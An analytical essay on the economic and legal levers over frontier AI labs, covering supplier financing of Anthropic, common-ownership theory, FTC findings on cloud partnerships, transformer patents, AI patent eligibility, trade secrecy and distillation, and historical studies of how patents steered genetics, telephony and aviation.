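Some suppliers are also lenders. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts set interest at 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent on notes issued during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion borrowed at the lower rate would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, which gives it another reason to want Anthropic to survive.

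Google's financing is tied more directly to Anthropic's sales. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google promised up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. The contract lets Google tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out in the published version. Under such terms, if Anthropic turned down a large customer, it could lose the customer's fees and delay an investment. The stock market listing has reduced this pressure because Anthropic now has far more cash of its own, and because Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the offering, leaving only $10 billion that Anthropic must still qualify for.

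How much a supplier can demand depends on how easily Anthropic could manage without it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that moves Anthropic's work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres, for which partners will provide the buildings and power, and has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Google's guaranteed minimum is about 14 per cent of all Anthropic's computing commitments and Amazon's is about 12 per cent, so losing either supplier would hurt Anthropic badly but might not stop it.

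Moving is slow, however. Software written for one type of chip may need rewriting for another. The FTC's staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Companies list a wide range of possible risks in prospectuses, so the warning doesn't show that a supplier has done this. Zinner likewise cautions that the suppliers' having contractual rights isn't evidence that they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

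Elon Musk's SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok but also sells it computing capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Further deals have raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Musk could take capacity away from Anthropic only by giving up some of this income or breaking a contract.

### Owning part of a rival

A company that owns shares in a competitor has a reason to compete less aggressively, even if the shares carry no votes. In the standard model, the company chooses whatever maximises

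π₁ + βπ₂

where π₁ is the profit from its own business, π₂ is the rival's profit and β is the fraction of the rival that it owns. Suppose a price cut would bring the company 100 and cost the rival 150. With no stake, the company gains 100. If it owns a tenth of the rival it also bears 15 of the rival's loss, so it nets 85 and still cuts the price. The stake changes its decision only if the rival's loss is more than 1/β times its own gain, which at a tenth means more than 1,000.

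With their actual stakes, Google would net about 80 from the same move against Anthropic, and Amazon about 78. Google would hold back only if the move cost Anthropic at least seven and a half times or so what Google gained, and Amazon only if the ratio were just under seven. Few moves would cost Anthropic that much relative to the investor's gain, so the shares alone give neither company much reason to compete less aggressively with Claude.

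Sales of computing could matter more. If the same price cut led Anthropic to buy 200 less from Google's cloud, and Google made a 30 per cent profit on those sales, Google would lose another 60 and net only 20. But Anthropic owes Google a minimum payment whatever happens, so its purchases give Google a reason not to cut prices only if they exceed that minimum or if Anthropic might fail to pay.

Economists have mostly studied a related situation called common ownership, in which the same investment funds own shares in several competitors. The model then assumes that a firm's managers serve their shareholders' whole portfolios, and gives the rival's profit a weight of

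λ = Σγₛb′ₛ / Σγₛbₛ

For each shareholder s, γₛ is their influence over the firm, bₛ is their stake in it and b′ₛ is their stake in the rival. If every shareholder with influence owns equal stakes in the two firms, λ is 1 and the managers behave as if the firms had merged, even if the stakes are only 5 per cent each. That is hard to believe without an explanation of how the funds make their wishes known. The formula also implies that common ownership matters less where founders hold most of the votes, as they do at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, because index funds have little influence there. Since Google's shares in Anthropic have no general vote, they should affect Google's behaviour but not Anthropic's.

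The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from US airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that tickets cost 3 to 7 per cent more than they would have if the airlines had separate owners. Part of the evidence was BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to any particular route.

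*Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the reported correlation between common ownership and airfares. The original measure combined ownership with each airline's share of the passengers on a route, and the paper found that the passenger shares produced the correlation. This is a serious problem because a change in demand on a route can move market shares and fares together, whoever owns the airlines. The airline evidence is therefore too weak to support confident predictions about AI companies.

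Studies of new products bear more closely on the direction of technology, and their results are mixed. *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol, 2018) examined whether makers of generic drugs entered a market once a brand's protection ended. A one-standard-deviation rise in common ownership between the generic maker and the brand-name company made entry 9 to 13 per cent less likely. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studied the extreme case of complete ownership, and estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the drug company takeovers in its sample were made to shut down a competing project.

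Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz argue in *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?* that shared owners can also encourage research. A firm normally ignores the benefit rivals get by learning from its discoveries, but an investor who also owns shares in those rivals profits from it. In their account, common ownership reduces innovation where firms sell close substitutes and increases it where they learn a great deal from each other. Frontier labs do both, so the theory doesn't settle which effect would be larger for them.

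### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published a study of them a year later with many details blacked out, so readers often cannot tell which company a finding concerns.

At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. At least one barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud. Microsoft once had an observer on OpenAI's board, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

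The cloud companies also learned a lot about their future competitors. At least one had its partner's customer numbers, and one tracked its partner's weekly revenue. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One described its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, which limited the investor's risk. One cloud company wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computers or use them itself.

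The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal or harmful to competition, and noted that the companies had used their rights to varying degrees. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, drew a stronger conclusion, saying that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two of the other commissioners dissented from part of the report. The study's information from the companies ends in September 2024, before OpenAI won the right to sell on every cloud and Anthropic took on most of its present commitments.

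### What a partner can decide about uses

A licensee can put a model to uses that the developer has passed over. Within the terms of its licence, Microsoft can build OpenAI's models into its own products and choose which of its customers to pursue. The cloud companies that sell Claude have less freedom. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic contracts directly with the customers who buy Claude through these companies and pays the cloud company a fee. Anthropic can therefore set the terms of use.

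Suppliers of computing can mainly slow a lab down, by delivering late, favouring their own models when machines are scarce, or declining to renew a contract. A cloud company could also forbid a particular use on its own machines, but a lab with several suppliers could move that work elsewhere. The published financing terms depend on chips delivered, rent paid and revenue earned, not on who uses the AI, so they favour the customer who pays more, whether that is a hospital or an army.

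No supplier or licensee can order researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI to train a model for a purpose that the lab's leaders reject. The clearest known confrontation was about where customers could buy OpenAI's models. OpenAI planned to sell them through Amazon, and Microsoft ended the dispute by giving up its exclusivity. Suppliers and licensees may also have quietly pressed the labs over how models are used without outsiders finding out, because even the FTC, which could compel the companies to produce their contracts, had to remove the most revealing parts before publishing them.

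## What patents and secrecy let an AI owner keep from others

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models come from a contract, which binds only the parties who sign it. But a patent holder can sue a company it has never dealt with, even one that made the same invention independently. If a firm keeps a method secret, its rivals have to work it out for themselves. Patents and secrecy therefore both affect how soon a rival can support a use that an owner refuses to support.

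### What one patent claim covers

A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define the invention and determine what the patent legally covers. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element in that claim, or a close equivalent. A company can therefore usually avoid infringement by leaving out one element, but not by adding features. Applicants prefer claims with few elements because these cover more products. Examiners resist such claims because they are more likely to cover something that already existed.

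Google's patents on the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, show how much depends on the wording. Google researchers published the design in June 2017, about three weeks after the company first applied for a patent on it. The original transformer had two halves: an encoder that reads the whole input, such as a German sentence, and a decoder that writes the output one word at a time, such as the English translation. The patent office granted the first patent in October 2019, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Lukasz Mieczyslaw Kaiser*, a list of one inventor's patents. The patent attorney Rapacke, in *What Founders Must Know*, explains that this patent requires the encoder-decoder design, so a product can use attention, the transformer's central mechanism, without infringing it. OpenAI's GPT models have only a decoder. That is why many people believe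 that Google's patent misses them, a view that appears in the online discussion *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*

Google's later patents make that belief less safe. Claim 1 of *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the first patent, lists no encoder. In plain words, it covers a computer system with these elements:

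1. A neural network turns an input sequence into an output sequence.
2. A decoder receives a representation of every item in the input.
3. The decoder produces the output step by step, using one or more subnetworks.
4. At each step, every subnetwork applies self-attention to the earlier output positions.
5. The self-attention uses a query, keys and values, all computed from the subnetwork's inputs.

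In the usual version of self-attention, the network compares the query q, which comes from the current position, with a key kⱼ from each earlier position j. It then adds up the values vⱼ, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query well:

output = Σ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

and d is the length of the key. Claim 1 does not specify this formula, so a rival could not escape it just by comparing queries and keys in some other way. A recurrent network, the older design that carries forward a running summary of the text, lacks elements 4 and 5 and falls outside the claim.

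Whether claim 1 covers a chatbot depends mostly on element 2. Google could argue that the user's question is the input and that the decoder receives a representation of every word in it. A rival could reply that its model handles one continuous stream of text, with no separate input, and that the inventors were describing a network with an encoder. Google would have a good answer to the encoder argument, because claim 7 adds a layer that attends to encoded inputs, and American courts generally presume that a feature added in a later claim is not already part of the first.

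Google also applied for a separate patent on decoders alone. In the first claim of *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), the system joins the input to the words it has already generated, passes the combined text through self-attention layers, scores the possible next words and picks one. A GPT model answers questions in nearly the same way. Google first applied to patent this design in October 2017, eight months before OpenAI published its first GPT model. The patent office granted patents under this title in January 2023 and January 2024, according to TREA's *Ryan Sepassi*, and another in July 2025, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot*. Applicants often narrow their claims before a grant, so the granted patents may cover less than the application did.

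Google may therefore hold rights over the core of its rivals' products until about 2038. It is not known to have sued any of them, and it has reasons not to. Microsoft has a large patent portfolio and could countersue, Google owns part of Anthropic, and a defendant could ask a court to cancel the patents. Even if Google won, it might not gain control. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American judges have had to consider whether money would be an adequate remedy and how the public would be affected before ordering an infringer to stop. A judge would hesitate to shut down a chatbot used by much of the population, so Google would be more likely to win royalties than a say over what its rivals' models do.

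### Why American courts reject many machine-learning patents

Section 101 of the US Patent Act lists what a patent can cover, and the courts have long excluded abstract ideas. Since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), judges have applied a two-step test. They first ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea, such as a way of settling financial trades. If it is, they ask whether the claim adds an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than the idea itself. Running the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough, and much software fails the test.

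In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive had four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and choose which television programmes to show in which places. Judge Timothy Dyk, quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the issue as whether claims are eligible if they only "apply established methods of machine learning to a new data environment". The court held that they are not. Crouch (2025) points out in *"Do it on AI" claims are Abstract Ideas* that the judges took care to leave room for patents on improvements to the machine-learning models themselves.

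Recentive objected that the court had confused eligibility with two other requirements, that an invention be new and not obvious. The objection has some force. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, found that the court's reasoning about the inventive concept looked very much like a test for obviousness. The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in July, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in December (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, 2025).

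The US patent office has meanwhile become more willing to treat AI methods as eligible for patents. In September 2025, one of its review panels ruled in *Ex parte Desjardins* that a Google DeepMind method for teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones was eligible because it improved how the model worked. The panel still rejected DeepMind's claims as obvious, and it told examiners to deal with weak applications mainly through the rules on novelty, obviousness and clear description. The office made the decision binding on its examiners in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* (2025). In December it issued a memorandum adding the decision to its routine guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case*.

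Fuga (2026) describes a deliberate split between the examination and enforcement of AI patents. A company can now get an AI patent more easily than it can win a lawsuit with one, because judges do not have to follow the patent office's view of the law. Such a patent may still frighten a small firm that cannot afford a lawsuit.

The *Recentive* ruling also limits anyone's power to keep others from using AI for a particular purpose. The first company to apply standard machine learning to hospital rotas or refugee logistics cannot obtain an enforceable patent on that idea alone, so rivals can enter the same field with their own models. Inventors of better training methods have a stronger legal position, and their patents could affect every use at once.

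### Who files AI patents

Apart from Google, the companies with the best models file few patents. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) counted US applications for AI patents in 2025. Samsung filed 682, Google 671 and Microsoft 585, while OpenAI filed 27, Anthropic seven and xAI none. DeepSeek had no patents on its technology anywhere.

The number of generative AI patent families published each year doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. A patent family groups the applications for a single invention in different countries. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, owned the most families, with 2,985, nearly all of which it had filed in 2023. Google had 1,083 and Microsoft 865. WIPO credits OpenAI with only 35 filings worldwide, mostly on products such as image and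 text editing rather than the design of its models. Other databases give OpenAI larger totals, including one cited by Rapacke that lists about 140 patents in 75 families, but OpenAI is far behind Google on any of these measures.

Inventors in China accounted for more than 43,000 of the generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, about three quarters of the total. Most of these have little force outside China, because a patent applies only in the country that grants it and Chinese applicants mostly file at home. In 2025, only about 9 per cent of all generative AI families had been published in two or more jurisdictions.

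Patent counts lag behind filings because patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the first filing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so applications for inventions it prompted in early 2023 began to appear only in the second half of 2024. When IFI CLAIMS released its count in July 2026, most new applications from after January 2025 would still have been unpublished. Its figures for 2025 must therefore miss many filings or count applications by publication date. An American applicant that does not file abroad can also ask the patent office not to publish its application until it grants the patent. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have filed many more applications than the counts show.

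### A patent truce for foundation models

Several large companies have agreed not to use some of their patents against each other. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) in April 2026. SAIL also named the payments company Block and the design software company Figma as members, and eBay and TD Bank as board observers (Shared AI License Foundation, 2026).

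Each member of the foundational AI patent commons gives the others a non-exclusive licence to use its patents in foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many purposes, and in the software that trains and supports them. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reports that members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties. The organisers took the idea from the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members have agreed not to assert patents against the Linux operating system.

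Anthropic gains access to far more patents through this exchange than it contributes. According to patent data that Scherer cites, IBM supplies about 60 per cent of the patents that qualify for the licence, Microsoft 32 per cent and Anthropic 0.3 per cent. Anthropic does contribute a larger share of its own portfolio, about 41 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for IBM and 3 per cent for Microsoft. Scherer credits SAIL's members with more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, but ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* describes the same figure as all the patents the companies have acquired and filed since 2019. If ip fray is right, the licence probably covers far fewer, because so little of IBM's and Microsoft's portfolios qualifies.

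SAIL also aims to protect members from firms that buy patents in order to sue. Such a firm sells no products, so its target cannot threaten to sue back. Under American law the buyer of a patent generally has to honour existing licences, so if IBM sold a qualifying patent to one of these firms, the firm could not use it against Anthropic's training methods. SAIL does not protect members from patents that come from non-members. The law firm CMS notes that members would have to deal with copyright separately.

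Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI had not joined when Scherer wrote in April. Without Google, the licence does not cover the transformer patents. It also excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field. Members have given up some power to stop one another from developing general AI but kept their power over specific uses. Genentech, for example, can use its partners' patents to train a foundation model and still sue them if they infringe its drug-design patents.

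### Why frontier labs prefer secrets

A patent applicant has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. A frontier lab that patents a training method would therefore be telling rivals how to train a better model, in exchange for a right that may fail in court and would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can buy a new drug and analyse it, but they cannot see how a competitor trained its model, so a lab might own a valid patent on a training method and never learn who was using it.

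Trade secret law can also protect valuable things that patents do not cover, such as a model's weights and the records of failed experiments, which are not inventions in the legal sense. To get this protection, the owner must take reasonable steps to keep them secret. WIPO infers from OpenAI's few patent filings that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving fast.

A serious weakness of trade secrecy is that anyone may use a secret method they discovered independently or worked out by studying a product they obtained honestly. A rival who does so may even patent the method. Under American law, a company that had used the method commercially for at least a year before the rival applied for the patent can usually keep using it, but cannot stop others from using it.

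Secrecy is worse for outsiders than patents are. When a patent expires, anyone can use the invention by following the instructions in the patent. A lab can keep a safety technique or a useful medical method secret indefinitely, and outsiders will not know to ask for it.

### How long the secrets last

Researchers carry much of a lab's knowledge in their heads. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. The law does punish people who take files with them. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. But a researcher who remembers that a certain approach failed can save a new employer months of work without copying any files, and the former employer would have trouble proving it in court.

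Google still owns its patent on the transformer, but all eight inventors named on it had left the company by 2023, and former employees helped to build competing models. Lukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI, Aidan Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere, and Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI, although he returned to Google in 2024. Anthropic's founders had previously worked at OpenAI. In Britain, where employers have more power to restrain departing staff, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some people on paid leave for up to a year before they could join a rival.

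A competitor can also learn from a model without hiring anyone. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. As in ordinary training, this raises the probability that the new model gives to each word of the example text. The developer gets a cheap supply of good answers, including worked solutions that would otherwise require experts, but it does not obtain the original model's weights or learn how the lab trained them.

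Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had tried to copy Claude by holding more than 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Such close competitors seldom cooperate, which suggests they thought the losses were serious.

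AI labs have weak legal remedies against competitors who train models on their outputs. Trade secret law offers little help, because an answer sold to a customer is hardly a secret. American copyright requires a human author, so it does not protect text that a model writes by itself. Labs' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, but suing for breach is of little use against a foreign company that uses false names. In practice, labs depend on closing accounts and hiding part of what their models produce, such as the full reasoning that precedes an answer.

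The open-weight lag roughly measures how long the advantage lasts. Raschka calculated it at about three months in early December 2026, a sixth of the usual delay before a patent office publishes an application. By the time rivals could read the application, open-weight models would probably have matched the system that first used the invention.

A rival can match a model's score within three months without learning how the model was made, by using different methods or more computing power. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Better detection of distillation could lengthen the lag considerably if that is how most of the catching up happens, but it will change little if the open-weight developers are mainly making their own discoveries.

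The lag also starts only when a lab releases a model. If a lab used a new model internally for four months first, its total lead over open-weight developers would be about seven months, and nobody outside the lab could distill the model during the first four. Before release, a lab therefore has the most freedom to choose how an advanced system is first used. It can use the system for its own research or offer it to a few selected partners. But waiting means giving up sales, and a rival may release something equally good in the meantime.

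### Who can own an invention made with AI

A lab might also gain power by owning what its models discover. Under American law, only a human can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human. Thaler had said that he contributed nothing to the ideas, so the court did not have to decide whether inventions that people make with an AI system's help can be patented.

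In February 2024 the patent office told its examiners that, for inventions made with AI, they should ask whether a person had made a significant contribution to each claim, using a test that courts had developed for human co-inventors. The office withdrew this approach in November 2025. The new guidance treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, that cannot be a co-inventor. If only one person used the AI, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention, meaning that he or she formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The test for co-inventors applies only when two or more people took part.

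The guidance is simpler for applicants, since examiners will rarely investigate how they had their idea. It is less reassuring in a lawsuit, where a competitor accused of infringement can demand the patent owner's records, including its exchanges with the model, and argue that the idea came entirely from the model. Courts have not settled how to treat a person who recognised the value of a model's answer.

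The labs have mostly left the rights to outputs with their customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms assign to the customer whatever rights the company has in them. This assignment doesn't make an output patentable, so the customer still needs a human inventor to obtain a patent. However, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company expected to earn money through licensing and intellectual property agreements as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery. A company like OpenAI could do this only through a new contract with the customer, because owning a model does not by itself give the company ownership of what people discover with it.

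### A drug designed by a lab's model

Suppose a chemist at a drug company gives an AI lab's model the structure of a protein that causes a disease and asks for molecules that would block it. The model proposes 200. The company makes and tests them all, and one works.

It is unclear whether the chemist is the inventor. American courts have held that conceiving a new chemical requires knowing its structure and a way to make it, and here the structure came from the model. The chemist would have a stronger case if they had specified the part of the molecule that does the blocking, or altered the model's suggestion after the first tests. For some unpredictable inventions, courts have also accepted that a person completes the idea only when an experiment succeeds, which would help the chemist. The people who built the model have a weaker case, since they had never thought about this protein.

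| Arrangement | Who could own a patent on the molecule | What the lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | The drug company, if its chemist conceived the molecule | Fees for using the model |
| Revenue-sharing contract | The drug company, on the same condition | Fees and a share of sales |
| Lab scientists help to conceive the molecule | Both companies, unless a contract gives it to one | Its contractual share, or the right to exploit the patent itself |
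| The lab works alone | The lab, if its scientists conceived the molecule | All the income |
| No person conceived the molecule | Nobody | Whatever fees or payments a contract provides |

Joint ownership of a patent without a contract would be awkward, because under American law each owner may use or license the patent without paying the other. Drug companies would insist on settling this in advance.

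Even without a patent on the molecule, the drug company could still have other protection. If its staff invented a way of making the drug or giving it to patients, they could patent that. The US Food and Drug Administration also gives most drugs with a new active ingredient five years of protection from generic competitors that want to rely on the original trial results, whether a person or an AI designed the molecule.

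A lab could not use a patent on its model to claim a drug that a customer discovered with the model. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that a patent on a method of finding drugs did not cover a drug found with it, because the method had produced information and the drug company had manufactured the drug in some other way. Unless the lab helped invent the molecule, whether it shares in the discovery depends on its contract with the customer.

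If the lab developed the drug itself, it would have to rely more on patents, because rivals could analyse any pill it sold. It could still keep the weights of the model that discovered the drug secret by offering the model only as an online service. A lab with a large lead could run its private model on many diseases at once and apply for patents on the best molecules before anyone else had a comparable system. Those patents would last for years after open-weight models had caught up.

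The payment terms could also affect which diseases the lab works on. If the lab took 3 per cent of sales, it would earn $300 million from a drug that sold $1 billion a year for ten years. It would earn $6 million from a treatment for a disease of poor countries that sold $20 million a year over the same period, even if that treatment saved more lives. Under usage fees, the lab would earn the same from both projects if they needed the same amount of computing. A share of sales would give the lab a reason to help with the first drug and neglect the second, unless its controllers were willing to give up the extra income.

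## How patent holders have steered other technologies

A patent holder who collects a royalty takes part of the profit from other people's work. If the royalty, or a refusal to license, leads those people to work on something else, the patent also changes the direction of the technology. The two effects are hard to separate because inventors tend to patent the most promising ideas, which rivals also tend to build on. A patented invention can therefore attract a lot of later work even while the patent discourages some of it. Economists have addressed this by studying cases in which something close to chance decided which inventions were protected.

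### Two studies of human genes

In 1999 the private firm Celera began sequencing the human genome, competing with the public Human Genome Project. Celera published an incomplete draft in 2001 and stopped, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in that draft. Until then, Celera used contracts rather than patents to control the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

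*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared Celera's 1,682 genes with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. Celera's terms cannot explain the whole gap, because public scientists had first targeted the genes they already knew to be medically important.

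Williams therefore also compared Celera genes with each other. The public project reached 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict in which year the project reached it. Research on each group picked up when its genes became free. Scientists were soon publishing at about the same rate on both, but knowledge of what the genes do stayed roughly a year behind in the group that became free later. Across all the tests, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. This estimate leaves out any effect Celera had on the speed of the public project. If competition from Celera made the project work faster, medicine may have gained overall.

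In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) matched the gene sequences claimed in American patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They first compared genes in successful applications with genes in failed ones. Their second method relied on some patent examiners being more lenient than others, which makes a grant partly a matter of luck. By both methods, gene patents had no meaningful effect on later innovation on average.

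The results most likely differ because Celera controlled access to its data, and anyone who wanted the data had to accept the company's terms first. A patent application publishes the sequence, so scientists could read it whether or not the office granted the patent. Sampat and Williams were therefore comparing two sets of published sequences that differed only in whether someone had the right to sue. That right probably mattered little to university scientists, few of whom checked for patents before starting a project. This explanation is not certain, because Celera was also applying for patents on its genes, and fear of those patents may have deterred some companies.

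An average near zero can also hide individual cases. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two breast cancer genes to stop other American laboratories from selling tests for those genes, until the Supreme Court struck down its main claims in 2013.

### What happened when patents disappeared

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied a much wider range of technologies. They collected 1,357 decisions in which the Federal Circuit ruled on whether a patent was valid. A computer program assigns three judges to each case at random, and the judges differ enormously: the most lenient voted against patents 24 per cent of the time and the harshest 76 per cent. If three judges vote against patents at rates f₁, f₂ and f₃, the chance that a majority of them strikes one down is

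P = f₁f₂f₃ + f₁f₂(1 − f₃) + f₁(1 − f₂)f₃ + (1 − f₁)f₂f₃

Three judges with invalidation rates of 30 per cent would together strike down 22 per cent of patents, while three with rates of 60 per cent would strike down 65 per cent. Two equally good patents can therefore have different outcomes depending on which judges are assigned.

Inventors must cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has invalidated them, so Galasso and Schankerman could count how many later patents built on each one. Invalidation raised citations from other owners by about 50 per cent over the next five years. The increase began only after two years, which fits new research better than publicity from the case. Citations rose by about 178 per cent in computers and communications and 320 per cent in medical instruments and biotechnology, but barely changed in drugs, chemicals and machinery. Galasso and Schankerman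 derived these figures from each field's complexity and how widely its patents were spread among owners. Separate estimates for each field supported the results for computers and medical instruments, but not a similar result for electronics. Nearly all of the effect came from small firms building on patents that large firms had lost.

In Galasso and Schankerman's model, a large patent owner may turn away a paying customer because it doesn't know what the small firm's idea is worth. Suppose an improvement costs 60 to develop and will be worth either 70 or 110, and only the small firm knows which. The owner can ask for a fee of 10, which the small firm will always accept, or 50, which it will accept only if the improvement is worth 110. Asking for 50 earns more on average whenever the owner thinks the chance of the higher value is above one in five. An improvement worth 70 is then never developed,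 although both firms could have profited from it and the owner had no wish to stop it.

This kind of pricing changes a technology's direction as well as its speed, because it eliminates the less lucrative uses first, which would often include treatments for poor patients. The size of the effect is less certain for ordinary patents, since those that reach the appeals court are unusually valuable and someone already wanted them invalidated.

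A 1956 settlement with the US government ended the Bell System's exclusive control of thousands of patents. In the 1950s Bell ran nearly all of America's long-distance telephone service, and its factories made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. The government had sued in 1949 to break it up, but the Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories, lobbied to keep it whole. The settlement required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. More than half of the patents, including those on the transistor, were mainly useful in other industries.

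*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares 4,533 of the Bell patents with about 70,000 others of the same age and technical class that inventors had previously cited as often. Citations of the Bell patents by other companies rose by 17 per cent in five years. The rise was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Bell had been charging royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales, so even a modest royalty, together with the need to negotiate, seems to have kept many small firms away.

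None of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry that the government had meant to open. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so an inventor with free use of every Bell patent still had nobody to sell to. In the 2020 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase in innovation only in other industries. Free patents thus changed what outsiders worked on only where they could reach customers. Bell's own research shifted towards telecommunications because the settlement confined the company to that business.

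### The Wright brothers and the aircraft pool

The Wright brothers' patent of 1906 covered their method of keeping an aeroplane level by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. Glenn Curtiss, an engine maker, used hinged flaps called ailerons instead. According to ABA Journal's *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine*, the Wright Company was suing his firm by August 1909, and Curtiss argued that the brothers' breakthrough depended on earlier work by others. A federal judge ruled for the Wrights in 1913 and read the patent broadly enough to cover ailerons. Curtiss then changed his controls so that only one aileron moved at a time, to try to avoid the patent.

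In December 1916 Wright-Martin, the company that by then owned the patent, demanded 5 per cent of every manufacturer's revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The United States was about to enter the First World War and needed aircraft. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* recounts that a government aviation committee responded in March 1917 by proposing a patent pool with a royalty of 1.25 per cent. The manufacturers resisted, but Congress had already approved a bill letting the government acquire the patents it needed. The manufacturers formed the pool that summer. Each member could use the others' patents for a fixed fee of $200 per aircraft, most of which went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss.

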